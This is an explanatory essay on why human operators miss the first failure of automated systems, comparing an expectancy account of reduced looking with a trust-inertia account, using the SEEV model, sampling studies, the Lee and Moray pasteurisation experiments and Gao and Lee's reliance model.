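# Why operators miss the first automation failure: low expectation or slow-changing trust

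## What a first-failure miss is and where it can arise

Many skilled jobs now consist largely of watching automation work. Pilots watch autopilots, plant operators watch control systems, and drivers of partly automated cars watch the car steer. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, Sheridan described this change in 1970 as a shift from active to supervisory control, which made the operator more like an executive. The operator's remaining job is to step in when the automation goes wrong. With good automation this is rarely needed, and operators often fail to step in the first time it is, more often than they do with later errors.

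Researchers have two main explanations for why operators miss the first automation failure. One is that a long record without failures has taught operators to expect nothing new from the automated display, so they look at it less. The other is that operators' trust in the automation changes slowly, so they keep deferring to it even when they can see evidence of an error. The remedy depends on the cause, because an operator who didn't look needs a reason to look or a more noticeable display, while one who looked and deferred needs a reason to believe the gauge over the automation.

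### The gauge that drifts

An operator in a flight simulator might be using one hand to keep a wandering cursor centred on a target, which takes nearly all her attention. Automation monitors four engine gauges off to the side and corrects any reading that leaves its normal range. Over twenty-five minutes the gauges drift out of range twenty times, and the automation corrects them every time. Then the oil temperature starts to climb, the automation does nothing, and no warning light comes on. She has perhaps thirty seconds to step in.

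The uncorrected drift is the *first failure*, meaning the first error the automation makes while this operator is using it. The definition is specific to the operator because a system can have a known failure rate while most of its users have never encountered a failure. Slides from the National Academies give the example of an error that has a frequency of 0.1% in the population but that the typical user never encounters. Our operator also could not learn much from twenty clean corrections, because automation that failed independently on one drift in a hundred would still correct all twenty about 82% of the time (0.99 to the twentieth power).

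If she doesn't detect the failure or act on it in time, that is a *first-failure miss*. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the deadline, so an operator who spots the needle after a minute has still missed a thirty-second failure. The gauge readings are the *raw data* she can use to check the automation. The automation's failure is a *silent failure*, or automation miss, because the automation neither corrected the problem nor gave any sign of it. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in the same way for cars. One of its examples is a lane-keeping system that loses track of a lane boundary and starts following another road marking without alerting the driver.

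*Expectancy* is how likely the operator thinks it is that a display will show something new, such as a failure. *Trust* is her attitude that the automation will help her achieve her goals when the outcome is uncertain, and researchers usually measure it by asking for ratings. Expectancy and trust tend to change together over a long run without failures, but they are different. If the engines had never drifted, she would have little reason to look at the gauges even if she distrusted the automation. *Trust inertia* is the tendency of trust to stay near its earlier level when new evidence arrives.

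An older term for this is complacency. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find that most definitions of complacency require both monitoring below some appropriate rate and a resulting lapse in performance. Many experimenters, however, have counted a missed or late detection as complacency in itself. Merritt and colleagues point out that this is somewhat circular, because the miss is used as evidence of its own supposed cause. The term "first-failure miss" refers only to the outcome, whatever its cause.

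### Four ways to lose the failure

Between the needle starting to climb and the operator's hand reaching the override, at least four things can go wrong:

1. *Looking.* Her eyes stay on the tracking task and never reach the gauge while it drifts.
2. *Noticing.* Her eyes land on the gauge, but the changed reading doesn't register.
3. *Interpreting.* She sees that the needle is high and takes it for a passing fluctuation, or for something the automation already has in hand.
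4. *Acting.* She realises that the automation has failed and still doesn't intervene, perhaps because she is waiting for it to recover.

Radiology has long had a similar scheme. Kundel, Nodine and Carmody recorded clinicians' eye movements as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules, and sorted the missed nodules by how long the clinicians had looked at them. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* gives the sorting rule. If the clinician never fixated the nodule, the miss was a search error. If the eyes came within 2.8 degrees of it for less than 600 milliseconds, it was a recognition error, and if they stayed longer, a decision error. About 30% of the misses were search errors, 25% recognition errors and 45% decision errors, so the clinician had looked at the nodule in roughly 70% of them.

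Those percentages don't apply to the engine gauges, where a larger share of misses should come from not looking. The clinician's only task at that moment is to find the nodule, which is faint and ambiguous. The operator has a second task that draws her eyes away from the gauges, but a needle outside its marked range is easy to read once she looks.

Still, even experts can look at something without noticing it. The review *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted an image of a gorilla into five slices of a stack of lung scans. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not notice it, although they spent an average of nearly six seconds on those slices and their eyes rested on the gorilla for an average of 329 milliseconds. They were looking for small, round, white nodules, which the gorilla did not resemble.

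Gaze records can show fairly directly that an operator never looked at the gauge, though the operator may still have caught a moving needle in peripheral vision. It is harder to tell a failure to notice from a failure to interpret. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that the radiology scheme separates them by a single cut-off in viewing time, which may misclassify some errors because different abnormalities take different times to recognise. A cut-off for gauges would have the same problem, since a half-second glance may be long enough to recognise a needle deep in the red but too short for one that has only begun to creep.

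*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) avoided the cut-off by tracking what programmers did with the evidence. Its 36 participants supervised an AI coding agent whose work sometimes contained a planted defect that passed all the supplied checks. Of 71 such defects, 43 went unresolved. In 34 of the 43 cases, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, for instance by running the right test. In five, participants had the evidence on screen and didn't see what it meant. In the other four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The parallel with the engine operator is loose, because the programmers had to construct their evidence, while she only has to look, and they hadn't just sat through a long faultless run.

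The expectancy account predicts that the operator in the engine example will also miss the failure at the stages of looking and noticing. An operator who expects nothing new from a gauge seldom looks at it, and when she does, she is less ready to notice a change. (The SEEV model, which predicts where people look, includes expectancy as one of its four terms.) On the trust-inertia account, she may well look at the gauge and take in the reading, but then fail to interpret it correctly or act on it in time because she keeps trusting the automation for too long.

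The division isn't strict. Trust might also affect where people look, and so could cause misses at the looking stage. Low expectancy alone can also produce what looks like undue deference. Suppose the operator puts the chance of a failure at one in a thousand, and the reading she sees is 20 times more likely if the automation has failed than if it hasn't. By Bayes' rule, the odds of failure are then 20 to 999, or about 2%. If she goes back to tracking, she has drawn the right conclusion from her starting belief, and her trust hasn't been slow to change. If the reading were instead 10,000 times more likely under a failure, the odds would be about ten to one that the automation had failed. If she saw that reading and still deferred, something like trust inertia would be at work. So a miss strongly supports inertia only if the operator took in good evidence and changed her belief less than she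 should have.

### Silent failures and wrong recommendations

In a variation of this example, the gauges are all normal, but a message appears that an engine is overheating and that she should shut it down. This is an *automation false alarm*, a signal of a problem that doesn't exist. If she shuts the engine down, she makes a *commission error* by following a wrong recommendation. Researchers distinguish two habits here. *Reliance* is doing nothing because the automation signals no problem, and *compliance* is acting because it signals a problem or recommends an action.

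The two accounts may not explain both kinds of error equally well. In a silent failure, nothing alerts the operator, so she may never look at the gauges. A wrong recommendation does get her attention, and trust seems better suited to explaining why she believes it when the gauges contradict it. But she may comply without looking at the gauges at all. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of both kinds of error and concluded that attention plays a central role in each. We can therefore learn little about trust from an experiment on wrong recommendations unless it also measures whether people checked the raw data.

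People find silent failures harder to catch. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants monitored several automated displays of differing reliability and failed to detect automation misses about 2.5 times as often as automation false alarms. The participants encountered many failures, so this result concerns the type of error and doesn't show whether a miss is harder to detect when it is the first failure.

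Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, exposed each of their 192 participants to only one automation failure during simulated air traffic control. Some participants had automation that highlighted aircraft conflicts and near-misses but left them to resolve the conflicts, some had automation that resolved conflicts itself, and some had both. People with only the highlighting missed its failure more often than people with only the resolver missed that failure, by 42 percentage points. When people had both and only the resolver failed, they missed the failure less often than people with the resolver alone, by 8 points, and detected it 23.6 seconds faster. When both failed together, they missed the failure more often than the resolver-only group, by 15 points. Bowden and colleagues suggest that participants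 relied too heavily on the highlights to direct their attention. If so, the problem was where participants looked, although miss rates and detection times alone can't show that.

### One failure in half an hour

The engine example is modelled on real experiments. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 that people doing several tasks at once were much worse at detecting automation failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. People whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or varied.

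However, automation that fails repeatedly within a session is a poor stand-in for an autopilot. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore used only one failure and tested three groups. One group performed a full flight simulation, with tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring at the same time. Another did only the engine monitoring. The third did a simple visual vigilance task, watching a plain display for a rare signal. Sessions lasted 30 minutes, and the researchers compared detection in the first ten minutes with detection in the last ten.

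Each participant had only one automation failure to catch, so the detection rate is the share of participants who caught it. Among people doing all three flight tasks, that rate was lower than the detection rate for engine malfunctions that participants monitored under manual control. It was also lower late in the session than early. People who had only the engines to monitor did equally well in both periods.

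A simple version of the trust account does not easily explain this last result. The people who only monitored had watched the same automation run cleanly for just as long, so their trust had the same opportunity to build up. If trust had made them explain away a drifting gauge, they should have got worse too. The expectancy account fits the result better, since low expectancy does little harm when there is nowhere else to look. But this was one experiment with a yes-or-no outcome, and it was not designed to separate the two accounts.

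### Declining vigilance

The simple vigilance group also got worse, with more of its members detecting the signal in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. They had no engine automation to trust, so trust in automation can't explain their decline.

The vigilance decrement is a fall in performance over time on tasks that require sustained watching. In Mackworth's clock test, as the National Academies volume recounts, detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and more slowly after that. Researchers dispute the cause. Robertson and colleagues proposed in 1997 that people become mindless and withdraw effort from the task. Grier, Warm and colleagues (2003) tested that proposal with measures of workload and stress in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*. They argued instead that watching takes effort, which people can sustain only to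 a limited extent.

Reduced vigilance could also contribute to any first-failure miss. After twenty-five minutes of watching, the operator in the engine example has both low expectancy and high trust, so a miss at that point doesn't show which of the three factors caused it. The vigilance group's decline can't be clearly attributed to fatigue either, because people who have waited twenty minutes for a signal may also have stopped expecting one.

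To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to hold time on task fixed and vary something else. For example, two operators could both face a failure at minute twenty-five, one after a faultless run and the other after a warning that the automation sometimes fails. If the warned operator does better, tiredness can't be the reason. But this result wouldn't show whether the warning worked by changing her expectancy or her trust. To find out, the experimenter needs to know where she was looking and how she interpreted the gauge.

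## The expectancy account: operators stop looking because they expect no failure

People can read only a small part of a display at a time, so anyone who watches several instruments has to divide their looks among them. On the expectancy account, operators learn from a faultless run to expect no failure, so they rarely look at the automated display. They would neglect an ordinary thermometer for the same reason if its reading never changed. The account doesn't require operators to be lazy or to feel any particular way about automation.

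### How often people look at a moving dial

The psychologist John Senders proposed a rule for this rationing in 1964. He took it from the Nyquist-Shannon sampling theorem, which specifies how often you must read a fluctuating signal to reconstruct it. If the signal's fastest component repeats W times a second (its *bandwidth*), you need about 2W readings a second. So you must check a needle every five seconds if its fastest swing takes ten seconds, but only every 50 seconds if that swing takes 100.

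Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, describes how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a needle crossed a limit. They looked at each dial about 0.05 + 2.44W times per second, close to the theoretical 2W. With six dials, the relation was still almost perfectly linear but much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. By that formula, the slowest dial (0.03 Hz) got a look about every five seconds, although the theorem requires only one every 17, and the fastest (0.48 Hz) got about half the looks the theorem requires. One of Senders' explanations was that people forget what a slow dial was showing and go back to check. People look more at displays that change more, but looking was roughly proportional to W only with four dials.

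Eisma and two co-authors repeated the six-dial version with 86 participants and a modern eye tracker, and got nearly the same line as Senders. The slow dials got the fewest looks, and participants pressed the key within half a second of a crossing 31% of the time for the slowest dial, compared with at least 47% for each of the others. The expectancy account also predicts few looks and poor detection for a display on which automation leaves the operator nothing to do.

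Senders' participants had many hours of practice, but these participants had seen only a single dial for 20 seconds before they started, so they had little chance to learn which dials were fast. They seem to have relied largely on what the needles were doing at that moment. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its needle was close to the limit as when it was 45 degrees away, and fast-moving needles also drew their eyes, probably through peripheral vision. Some of Senders' rule may therefore come from movement attracting the eye rather than from learned expectation. In the engine example, a drifting needle might attract the operator's attention in the same way, though a needle that moves slowly, well away from a demanding tracking task, attracts the eye much less than one that swings.

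The engine gauges also raise a problem for the expectancy account. They drifted out of range twenty times in twenty-five minutes, so if the operator's looks followed movement, she would have kept looking. The account has to assume that her looks instead follow the frequency of events that require a response from her, and none of these drifts did.

Senders' experiments can't show whether people follow how fast a needle moves or how often it crosses its limits. Byrne and Kirlik (2004), in *Integrated Modeling of Cognition and the Information Environment*, pointed out that his fast needles were also the ones that crossed their limits most often. In their own version, fifteen students watched four gauges for an hour a day over five days, and the correlation between how fast a gauge moved and how often it went into alarm was 1.0, 0.75 or about 0.25, depending on the group. The strength of the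 correlation affected how the students sampled the gauges. With five students in each group the evidence is thin, but this is the kind of learning the expectancy account requires. People seem to adapt to how well a gauge's movement predicts the event they care about, and each time the automation successfully corrects a drifting needle, the operator learns that she doesn't need to worry about the drift.

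### The SEEV equation

How often a display changes is only one of the things that attract looks. Christopher Wickens and his colleagues combined four of them in the SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value. In its additive form, which Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, use, the equation is:

P(A) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(A) is the probability that the operator looks at area A. The capital letters on the right are properties of the area, and the small letters are weights that set how much each property counts.

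- *Salience* (S) is how strongly the area attracts the eye by itself, for instance through contrast or flashing.
- *Effort* (EF) is the cost of moving the eyes there, which grows with distance, hence the minus sign. In Eisma's replication, looks followed bandwidth much more closely when the fast dials were in the middle (a slope of 1.00W) than when they were at the outer edges (0.44W).
- *Expectancy* (EX) has the meaning given earlier, and modellers usually set it from the area's bandwidth.
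- *Value* (V) is the priority of the task that the area serves, multiplied by the area's relevance to that task.

An ideal observer would use only the last two terms, looking where something is likely to happen and where it would matter. Byrne and Kirlik say that salience and effort pull people away from this ideal, but that well-trained operators may largely overcome both influences. The model has no separate term for trust.

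To see what happens when expectancy falls, take the operator with her tracking task and her engine gauges, and set all four weights to 1. Give the tracking display a salience of 0.1, no effort, and an expectancy and value of 0.7 each, for a score of 1.5. Give the gauges a salience of 0.1, an effort of 0.2, and an expectancy and value of 0.4 each, for a score of 0.7. These scores aren't yet probabilities, but dividing each by the total gives a share of looks, and the gauges get 32%. Now let a faultless run reduce the expectancy of the gauges to zero. Their score drops to 0.3 and their share to 17%. The gauges are as important, as visible and as close as before, and she looks at them about half as much. (The inputs are invented, so only the direction of the change means anything.)

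Byrne and Kirlik give an earlier version of SEEV that multiplies expectancy by value instead of adding the two. In that version, the importance of the engines would give no reason to look at them to an operator who was certain that nothing would happen. When the terms are added, importance alone still prompts some looks. In Byrne and Kirlik's experiment, where each gauge was worth between one and eight points, adding predicted the students' dwell times better than multiplying did. If that holds for automated displays, operators who expect no failure will look less at a vital gauge, but they won't stop altogether.

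### What a faultless run teaches

How low should expectancy fall? Treat each drift that the automation ought to correct as a trial, and let p be the chance that it fails on any one of them. Suppose the operator starts with no idea what p is and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. If the chance of failure is p, the probability of n faultless trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. By Bayes' rule, her belief about p after such a run has the density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. The average of p under that density is her estimate of the chance that the next trial will fail:

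∫₀¹ p (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

This gives a 50% chance of failure before the first trial, 1/22 (4.5%) after the twenty clean corrections in the engine example, and 1/202 (0.5%) after 200. With a drift every 75 seconds, as in the example, she would expect a failure about every 27 minutes after twenty corrections and about every four hours after 200.

The uniform prior exaggerates the fall in expectancy, because few people start a flight simulator session believing that the automation is as likely to fail as to work. Suppose an operator starts out as confident as someone who has already seen 98 clean trials. She estimates the chance of failure at 1% at the start and 0.33% after 200 more clean trials. Her expectancy falls by two-thirds, whereas the uniform prior implies a hundredfold drop. If the expectancy account is right, a faultless session should therefore change looking most in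 people who began with doubts.

Another problem is that the formula may not predict much improvement after the first failure. Suppose the automation fails on trial 201. The operator with the uniform prior now estimates the chance of failure at 2/203, or about 1%. Her estimate has doubled, but it has risen by only half a percentage point, and it isn't obvious that such a small change would make her much better at catching the next failure. Yet operators do tend to catch later failures more often than the first, and the account is supposed to explain that difference.

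It could do so if looking depends on the ratio between small probabilities rather than the difference between them. Or the operator might learn something from the first failure that a running count leaves out, such as that this automation can fail at all. Wickens and colleagues' model treats the step from some expectancy to none as an ordinary step down a linear scale, but they acknowledge that people may not treat very low probabilities that way and that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones. This seems to me the least worked-out part of the account.

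### From too few looks to a missed failure

SEEV predicts where people look, and N-SEEV adds a noticing stage to predict what they miss. A simulated eye moves around a drawing of the cockpit at two fixations a second, guided by the four SEEV terms. The modellers then make an event appear and give it a salience, a value and an expectancy. Wickens and colleagues set the expectancy to 0 for a first failure and to 0.2 for an unexpected event that follows an earlier one. How long the eye takes to reach the event depends on where it was when the event began and how visible the event is from there. The modellers run the simulation 1,000 times, and the predicted miss rate is the share of runs in which the eye doesn't fixate the event within 7.5 seconds. These predictions have agreed fairly well with the miss rates of real pilots.

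Wickens and colleagues chose the limit of 7.5 seconds because it best fit an experiment by Nikolic, Orr and Sarter (2004), in which people had to notice changes in a simulated flight-mode display. They write that they had no firm basis for the limit beyond such fits. The participants were also expecting the changes. And the model equates noticing with fixating in time, so it cannot represent someone who looks straight at a gauge and fails to register the reading, or who registers it and explains it away.

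A simpler calculation shows why the frequency of looks matters. Suppose an operator looks at the gauges at random and independent times, with an average of m seconds between looks. The chance that she doesn't look for t seconds is then e^(−t/m). If she looks every 5 seconds on average, the chance that she doesn't look within 7.5 seconds is e^(−1.5), or 22%. If she looks every 10 seconds on average, it is e^(−0.75), or 47%. Halving the rate of looking therefore more than doubles her chance of missing a 7.5-second event. These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to data.

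Much of the risk comes from the irregular timing of looks. An operator who looked exactly every 5 seconds would look at least once in any 7.5-second period, and one who looked exactly every 10 seconds would miss only a quarter of such periods. Real scanning falls between random and perfectly regular, since people respond to the needles' movements and to the demands of their other tasks.

The chance of a miss also depends on how long the operator has to respond. The operator in the engine example has 30 seconds. If they looked at random times, 10 seconds apart on average, there would be only a 5% chance that they never looked in that period. For half of such operators to miss the failure purely because they didn't look, their looks would have to average about 43 seconds apart. So when a failure stays visible for a long time, the expectancy account can explain many misses only if operators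 look very rarely or sometimes fail to notice what is in view. Low expectancy could also make them less likely to notice. Wickens and colleagues point out that people respond more slowly to improbable events and often overlook unexpected changes outside the centre of vision, even fairly conspicuous ones.

### How neglect encourages more neglect

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, proposed a model in which looking less also affects what the operator later learns. The model starts with "complacency potential", a person's tendency to monitor automation less than the situation requires. Consistently reliable automation increases this tendency, and so can a favourable attitude to automation. The tendency is more likely to lead to neglect in some circumstances, such as when the operator is busy with other tasks and shifts attention away from the raw data.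 She may check the gauges less, or look at them without properly taking in their readings. Either way, she has a poorer grasp of what the engines are doing, but this has no visible effect while the automation works.

The operator skips a check, nothing bad happens, and she has more attention for the tracking task. This makes her more likely to skip the next check. The loop continues until she notices an automation failure, which reduces her complacency potential and leads her to check the gauges again.

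The loop also distorts the count behind the 1/(n + 2) formula. An operator who rarely looks at the gauges doesn't see most of the corrections and infers them from the absence of trouble. If the automation once failed to correct a drift and the needle returned to range by itself, she would probably count that as another success. Her estimate of the failure rate could then fall below what the automation's record justifies, and the less she looks, the fewer chances she has to correct that estimate.

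A railway near miss shows the same pattern without any automation. In May 2015, a team of track workers near Doncaster walked back from a work site while trains were running, without asking the signaller to block the line. According to *Complacency*, an Aerossurance article on safety investigations, they had done the same thing earlier without harm, so they assumed it would be fine after lunch.

Parasuraman and Manzey also found that both experts and novices show complacency, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. The expectancy account predicts both findings, which would be puzzling if complacency were a lack of skill. Practice with automation that works gives operators more evidence that it works, so experienced operators may expect a failure least.

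Their model belongs only partly to the expectancy account. A favourable attitude to automation is close to trust, and the trust-inertia account describes operators who look at a reading but give it too little weight.

### When looking rarely is the right policy

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to inferring complacency from misses. If a display hardly ever shows anything that matters, a sensible operator should hardly ever look at it, and will then miss some of the rare events. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they wrote that calling this complacency blames the operator for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". Moray added in 2003 that to show someone is complacent, an experimenter has to know how often an optimal observer would look, and then show that this person looks less often.

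The idea of an optimal rate of looking goes back to the 1960s. In Carbonell's model, as Byrne and Kirlik describe it, the operator divides her attention among instruments and tries to minimise the total penalty for the signals she misses. Sheridan's later model compares the benefit of an observation with the penalty for going without one.

The random-look calculation can be extended in the same spirit. Let each look at the gauges cost c, because it interrupts the tracking task, and let a missed failure cost M. Failures occur f times a second, the operator has D seconds to catch each one, and she makes λ looks a second. Her average cost per second is then:

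cλ + fM·e^(−λD)

Looking more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The total is lowest when her chance of missing a failure, e^(−λD), equals c/(fMD). If that ratio is 1 or more, the total is lowest if she never looks.

If the operator with the uniform prior loses 1 point for each look and 1,000 for each miss, and has 7.5 seconds to catch a failure, how often she should look depends on how often failures come. If they come every 25 minutes, close to what she expects after twenty clean corrections, she should look about every 4.7 seconds and will miss 20% of them. If they come every 50 minutes, she should look about every 8.2 seconds and will miss 40%. Once they are more than about two hours apart, she should ignore the gauges. After 200 clean corrections she expects a failure only every four hours, so she would be right to stop looking, even though an experimenter who counted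 misses would judge her very complacent.

One reply is that the stakes in a real cockpit are far higher. If a miss loses the operator 100,000 points instead of 1,000, her best policy is to look about every two seconds, even with failures four hours apart, and she will miss only about 2% of them. With stakes that high, it would be hard to defend a pilot's long neglect of the engines as optimal. But participants in a simulator know that nobody will crash, and they may reasonably put their effort into the tracking task, so high miss rates in the laboratory could partly reflect low stakes.

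Experimenters might also try to avoid setting a standard for optimal looking by comparing people who monitor automated gauges with people who control the same gauges by hand. This comparison doesn't answer Moray and Inagaki's objection, because the two groups have different jobs. Someone who must correct every drift ought to look more often than someone who must step in only when the automation fails.

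The most direct reply is to work out the standard for a particular task and compare people with it. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, did this for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. Their model scored how efficiently each participant divided attention. When they applied it to existing data, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had less efficient monitoring patterns, which counts against the idea that they were sampling optimally. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that this was inconsistent with blaming complacency for their poor monitoring overall. The improvement doesn't fit easily with a loop of growing neglect either, although people can monitor more efficiently without looking at the automated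 gauges more often.

Their model also implied that the optimal way to sample was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the calculation above, the best rate of looking falls as failures become rarer. The optimum evidently depends on what the modeller assumes about the task and its penalties, so any finding that operators look too little depends on those assumptions too.

The objection is a stronger argument against the word "complacency" than against the expectancy account. An operator who rarely looks at a reliable display will miss some first failures, whether or not looking rarely is sensible. If she looks as often as is sensible given what she knows, urging her to be more vigilant amounts to asking her to do her other tasks worse. A warning that corrects her estimate of the failure rate, or a gauge that is easier to see from where she is already looking, would change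 how often it is sensible for her to check.

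## The trust-inertia account: operators keep deferring because trust changes slowly

Some automation failures last so long that it is hard to attribute a miss to infrequent checks. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening before it ran aground. If the officers had compared the ship's position with another source at random times, once an hour on average, the chance of making no comparison in 24 hours would have been e^(−24), or practically zero. Either they checked much less often than that, or they came across evidence of the error and did not act on it.

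The trust-inertia account is about operators who do come across the evidence and still leave the problem to the automation.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) cites the grounding as an example of misplaced trust. It also suggests why trust might lag behind what an operator knows. It uses a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude, so an operator could change her belief about a pump as soon as it misbehaves but take longer to change her attitude to it, and longer still to reach for the switch.

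### Trust in a pasteurisation plant

The evidence that trust has inertia goes back to an experiment John Lee and Neville Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and could set its two pumps and heater individually to automatic or manual control. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that participants completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days. Lee and Moray introduced pump faults on trials 26 and 40, and participants rated their trust on a 10-point scale after every trial. The ratings rose slowly while the pump worked and fell substantially after each fault.

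The evidence for inertia comes from the trials after the fall in trust, since a large fall doesn't itself look much like inertia. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation on four experiments with a simulated plant of this kind, found that faults kept affecting trust for several trials. Recovery also took time, and Lee and See note that trust in the pump never fully recovered when its reliability improved. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it.

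Lee and Moray first fitted an ordinary regression, in which trust depended on whether there was a fault and on the plant's efficiency (its output divided by its input). This had no memory of earlier trials, so they went on to a time-series model. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write it as:

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t)

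T(t) is trust on trial t, P(t) is the plant's performance, F(t) records whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random noise. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, with A₂ negative if faults reduce trust. φ₂ and φ₃ set how much the previous trial's performance and fault still affect trust. The inertia comes mostly from φ₁, the share of the previous trial's trust that carries over to the current one.

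Suppose, for example, that φ₁ is 0.5, a fault lowers trust by 2 points on the trial where it occurs, and nothing else affects trust. After a single fault, trust is 2 points below its starting level, then 1 point below on the next trial, then half a point. If the fault persists, trust is 2 points below, then 3, then 3.5, and it levels off at 4 points below. Trust can therefore fall sharply at first and still have inertia, because the drop on the first bad trial is only half the drop that a permanently faulty pump eventually causes.

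Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model doesn't explain why trust should be a linear combination of these terms, and that it applies only where measures of performance and faults are available. The ratings are also questionable. According to *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024), the instructions told participants that they would "assess the plant's performance" by its predictability, its dependability, their faith in it and their trust in it. That wording may have tied the ratings to performance. If so, participants may have rated the plant lower after a bad trial without becoming much less willing to rely on it, which is what matters for a missed failure.

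Lee examined that willingness more directly in a second experiment. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence in manual control and individual biases accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in how much people used the three automatic controllers.

### Gao and Lee's model of reliance

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models how trust leads to decisions by building on decision field theory, a general theory of choice by Busemeyer and Townsend. In that theory, a person's preference builds up as their attention moves among the possible outcomes of a choice, and they choose once the preference passes a threshold.

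Gao and Lee illustrate this with an operator who, under automatic control, will gain 500 points if a fault affects manual control and lose 500 if it affects the automation. Under manual control, she will lose 200 points in the first case and gain 200 in the second. If she gives a fraction w of her attention to the possibility of an automation fault, and every point counts equally, the average advantage of automatic control is 700(1 − 2w) points. When w is 0.1, the advantage is 560 points. An operator who hardly thinks about the automation failing will therefore strongly prefer automatic control, so something like expectancy has a place in this theory too.

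The original theory covers one decision at a time. Operators make a series of decisions, and each affects what they will see before the next. Gao and Lee linked the decisions by adding beliefs that change with experience. Leaving aside the case where the operator can't observe the automation, the main equations are:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁)[C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

T(n) = (1 − s)T(n−1) + s·B(n) + ε(n)

P(n) = T(n) − SC(n)

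C is the automation's actual capability, B is the operator's belief about that capability, and T is her trust in the automation. SC is her self-confidence in manual control, which follows an equation like the one for trust. P now stands for her preference for automatic control, and ε is noise. She switches to manual control when P falls below −θ and back to automatic when it rises above θ. Between those limits, she stays in her current mode.

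In this model, an operator can be slow to take over for three reasons. If the display conveys the automation's state poorly, b₁ is high and her belief changes slowly. If s is low, her trust follows her belief slowly, which is the model's version of trust inertia. If θ is high, she needs a strong preference before she switches.

Gao and Lee set s at 0.5, a value they took from Lee and Moray's study. For a plant with an informative display they set b₁ at 2 and θ at 0.27, and they gave operators an initial preference of 0.3 for automatic control. Suppose an operator's belief and trust both start at 1 and her self-confidence stays at 0.7. The automation's capability then drops from 1 to 0 and stays there. Without the noise, the model gives:

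| Step after the failure | Belief | Trust | Preference for automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.31 | −0.39 |

The operator takes over at step 3. By step 2 she already trusts the automation less than she trusts herself, but the difference is too small to make her switch. If each step lasts more than ten seconds, she will miss a thirty-second deadline.

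Without trust inertia (s = 1), she would take over at step 2. A less informative display can delay her much more than trust inertia does. With b₁ at 10, the value Gao and Lee used for such a display, she takes over at step 10 with trust inertia and at step 9 without it. Most of the delay then comes from her slow discovery that the automation has failed.

Gao and Lee compared the model with data from 24 people who ran a pasteurisation plant in four-minute trials. Some heard sounds that reflected the state of the plant, and others heard unrelated noise. Faults affected the automatic control on one day and the manual control on another, and grew over ten trials. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in how much people used automatic control, depending on the condition.

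The full model fits well, but trust inertia contributes little to the fit. Gao and Lee changed one setting at a time in the condition with informative sound and manual faults first, where the full model accounted for 79% of the variance. The figure was 77% when they removed trust inertia by setting s to 1, 80% when they let belief follow the automation's capability perfectly, and 6% when they set the threshold to zero. Participants tended to spend all of a trial or none of it in automatic control, and the model can't reproduce that without a threshold. This was one condition of four, and when either lag was removed, the other may have compensated. Even so, the results suggest reluctance to switch more than slow-changing trust.

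The model also predicted trust ratings less accurately when the automation was the first thing to fail. The correlation between predicted and actual trust was 0.73 in those conditions, compared with about 0.9 when participants had already dealt with manual faults.

### One failure after 200 successes

The operator with the uniform prior counts every trial, so one failure after 200 successful corrections should lower their reliability estimate only from 99.5% to 99.0%. It would take 200 failures in a row to lower it to 50%.

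A different operator moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards the latest result after each trial, without keeping count. A success moves it towards 100% and a failure towards 0%. After 200 successes her estimate is practically 100%, and one failure takes it to 90%. Seven failures in a row would take it below 50%. If the automation instead works for the 20 trials after the first failure, her estimate will rise to 98.8%.

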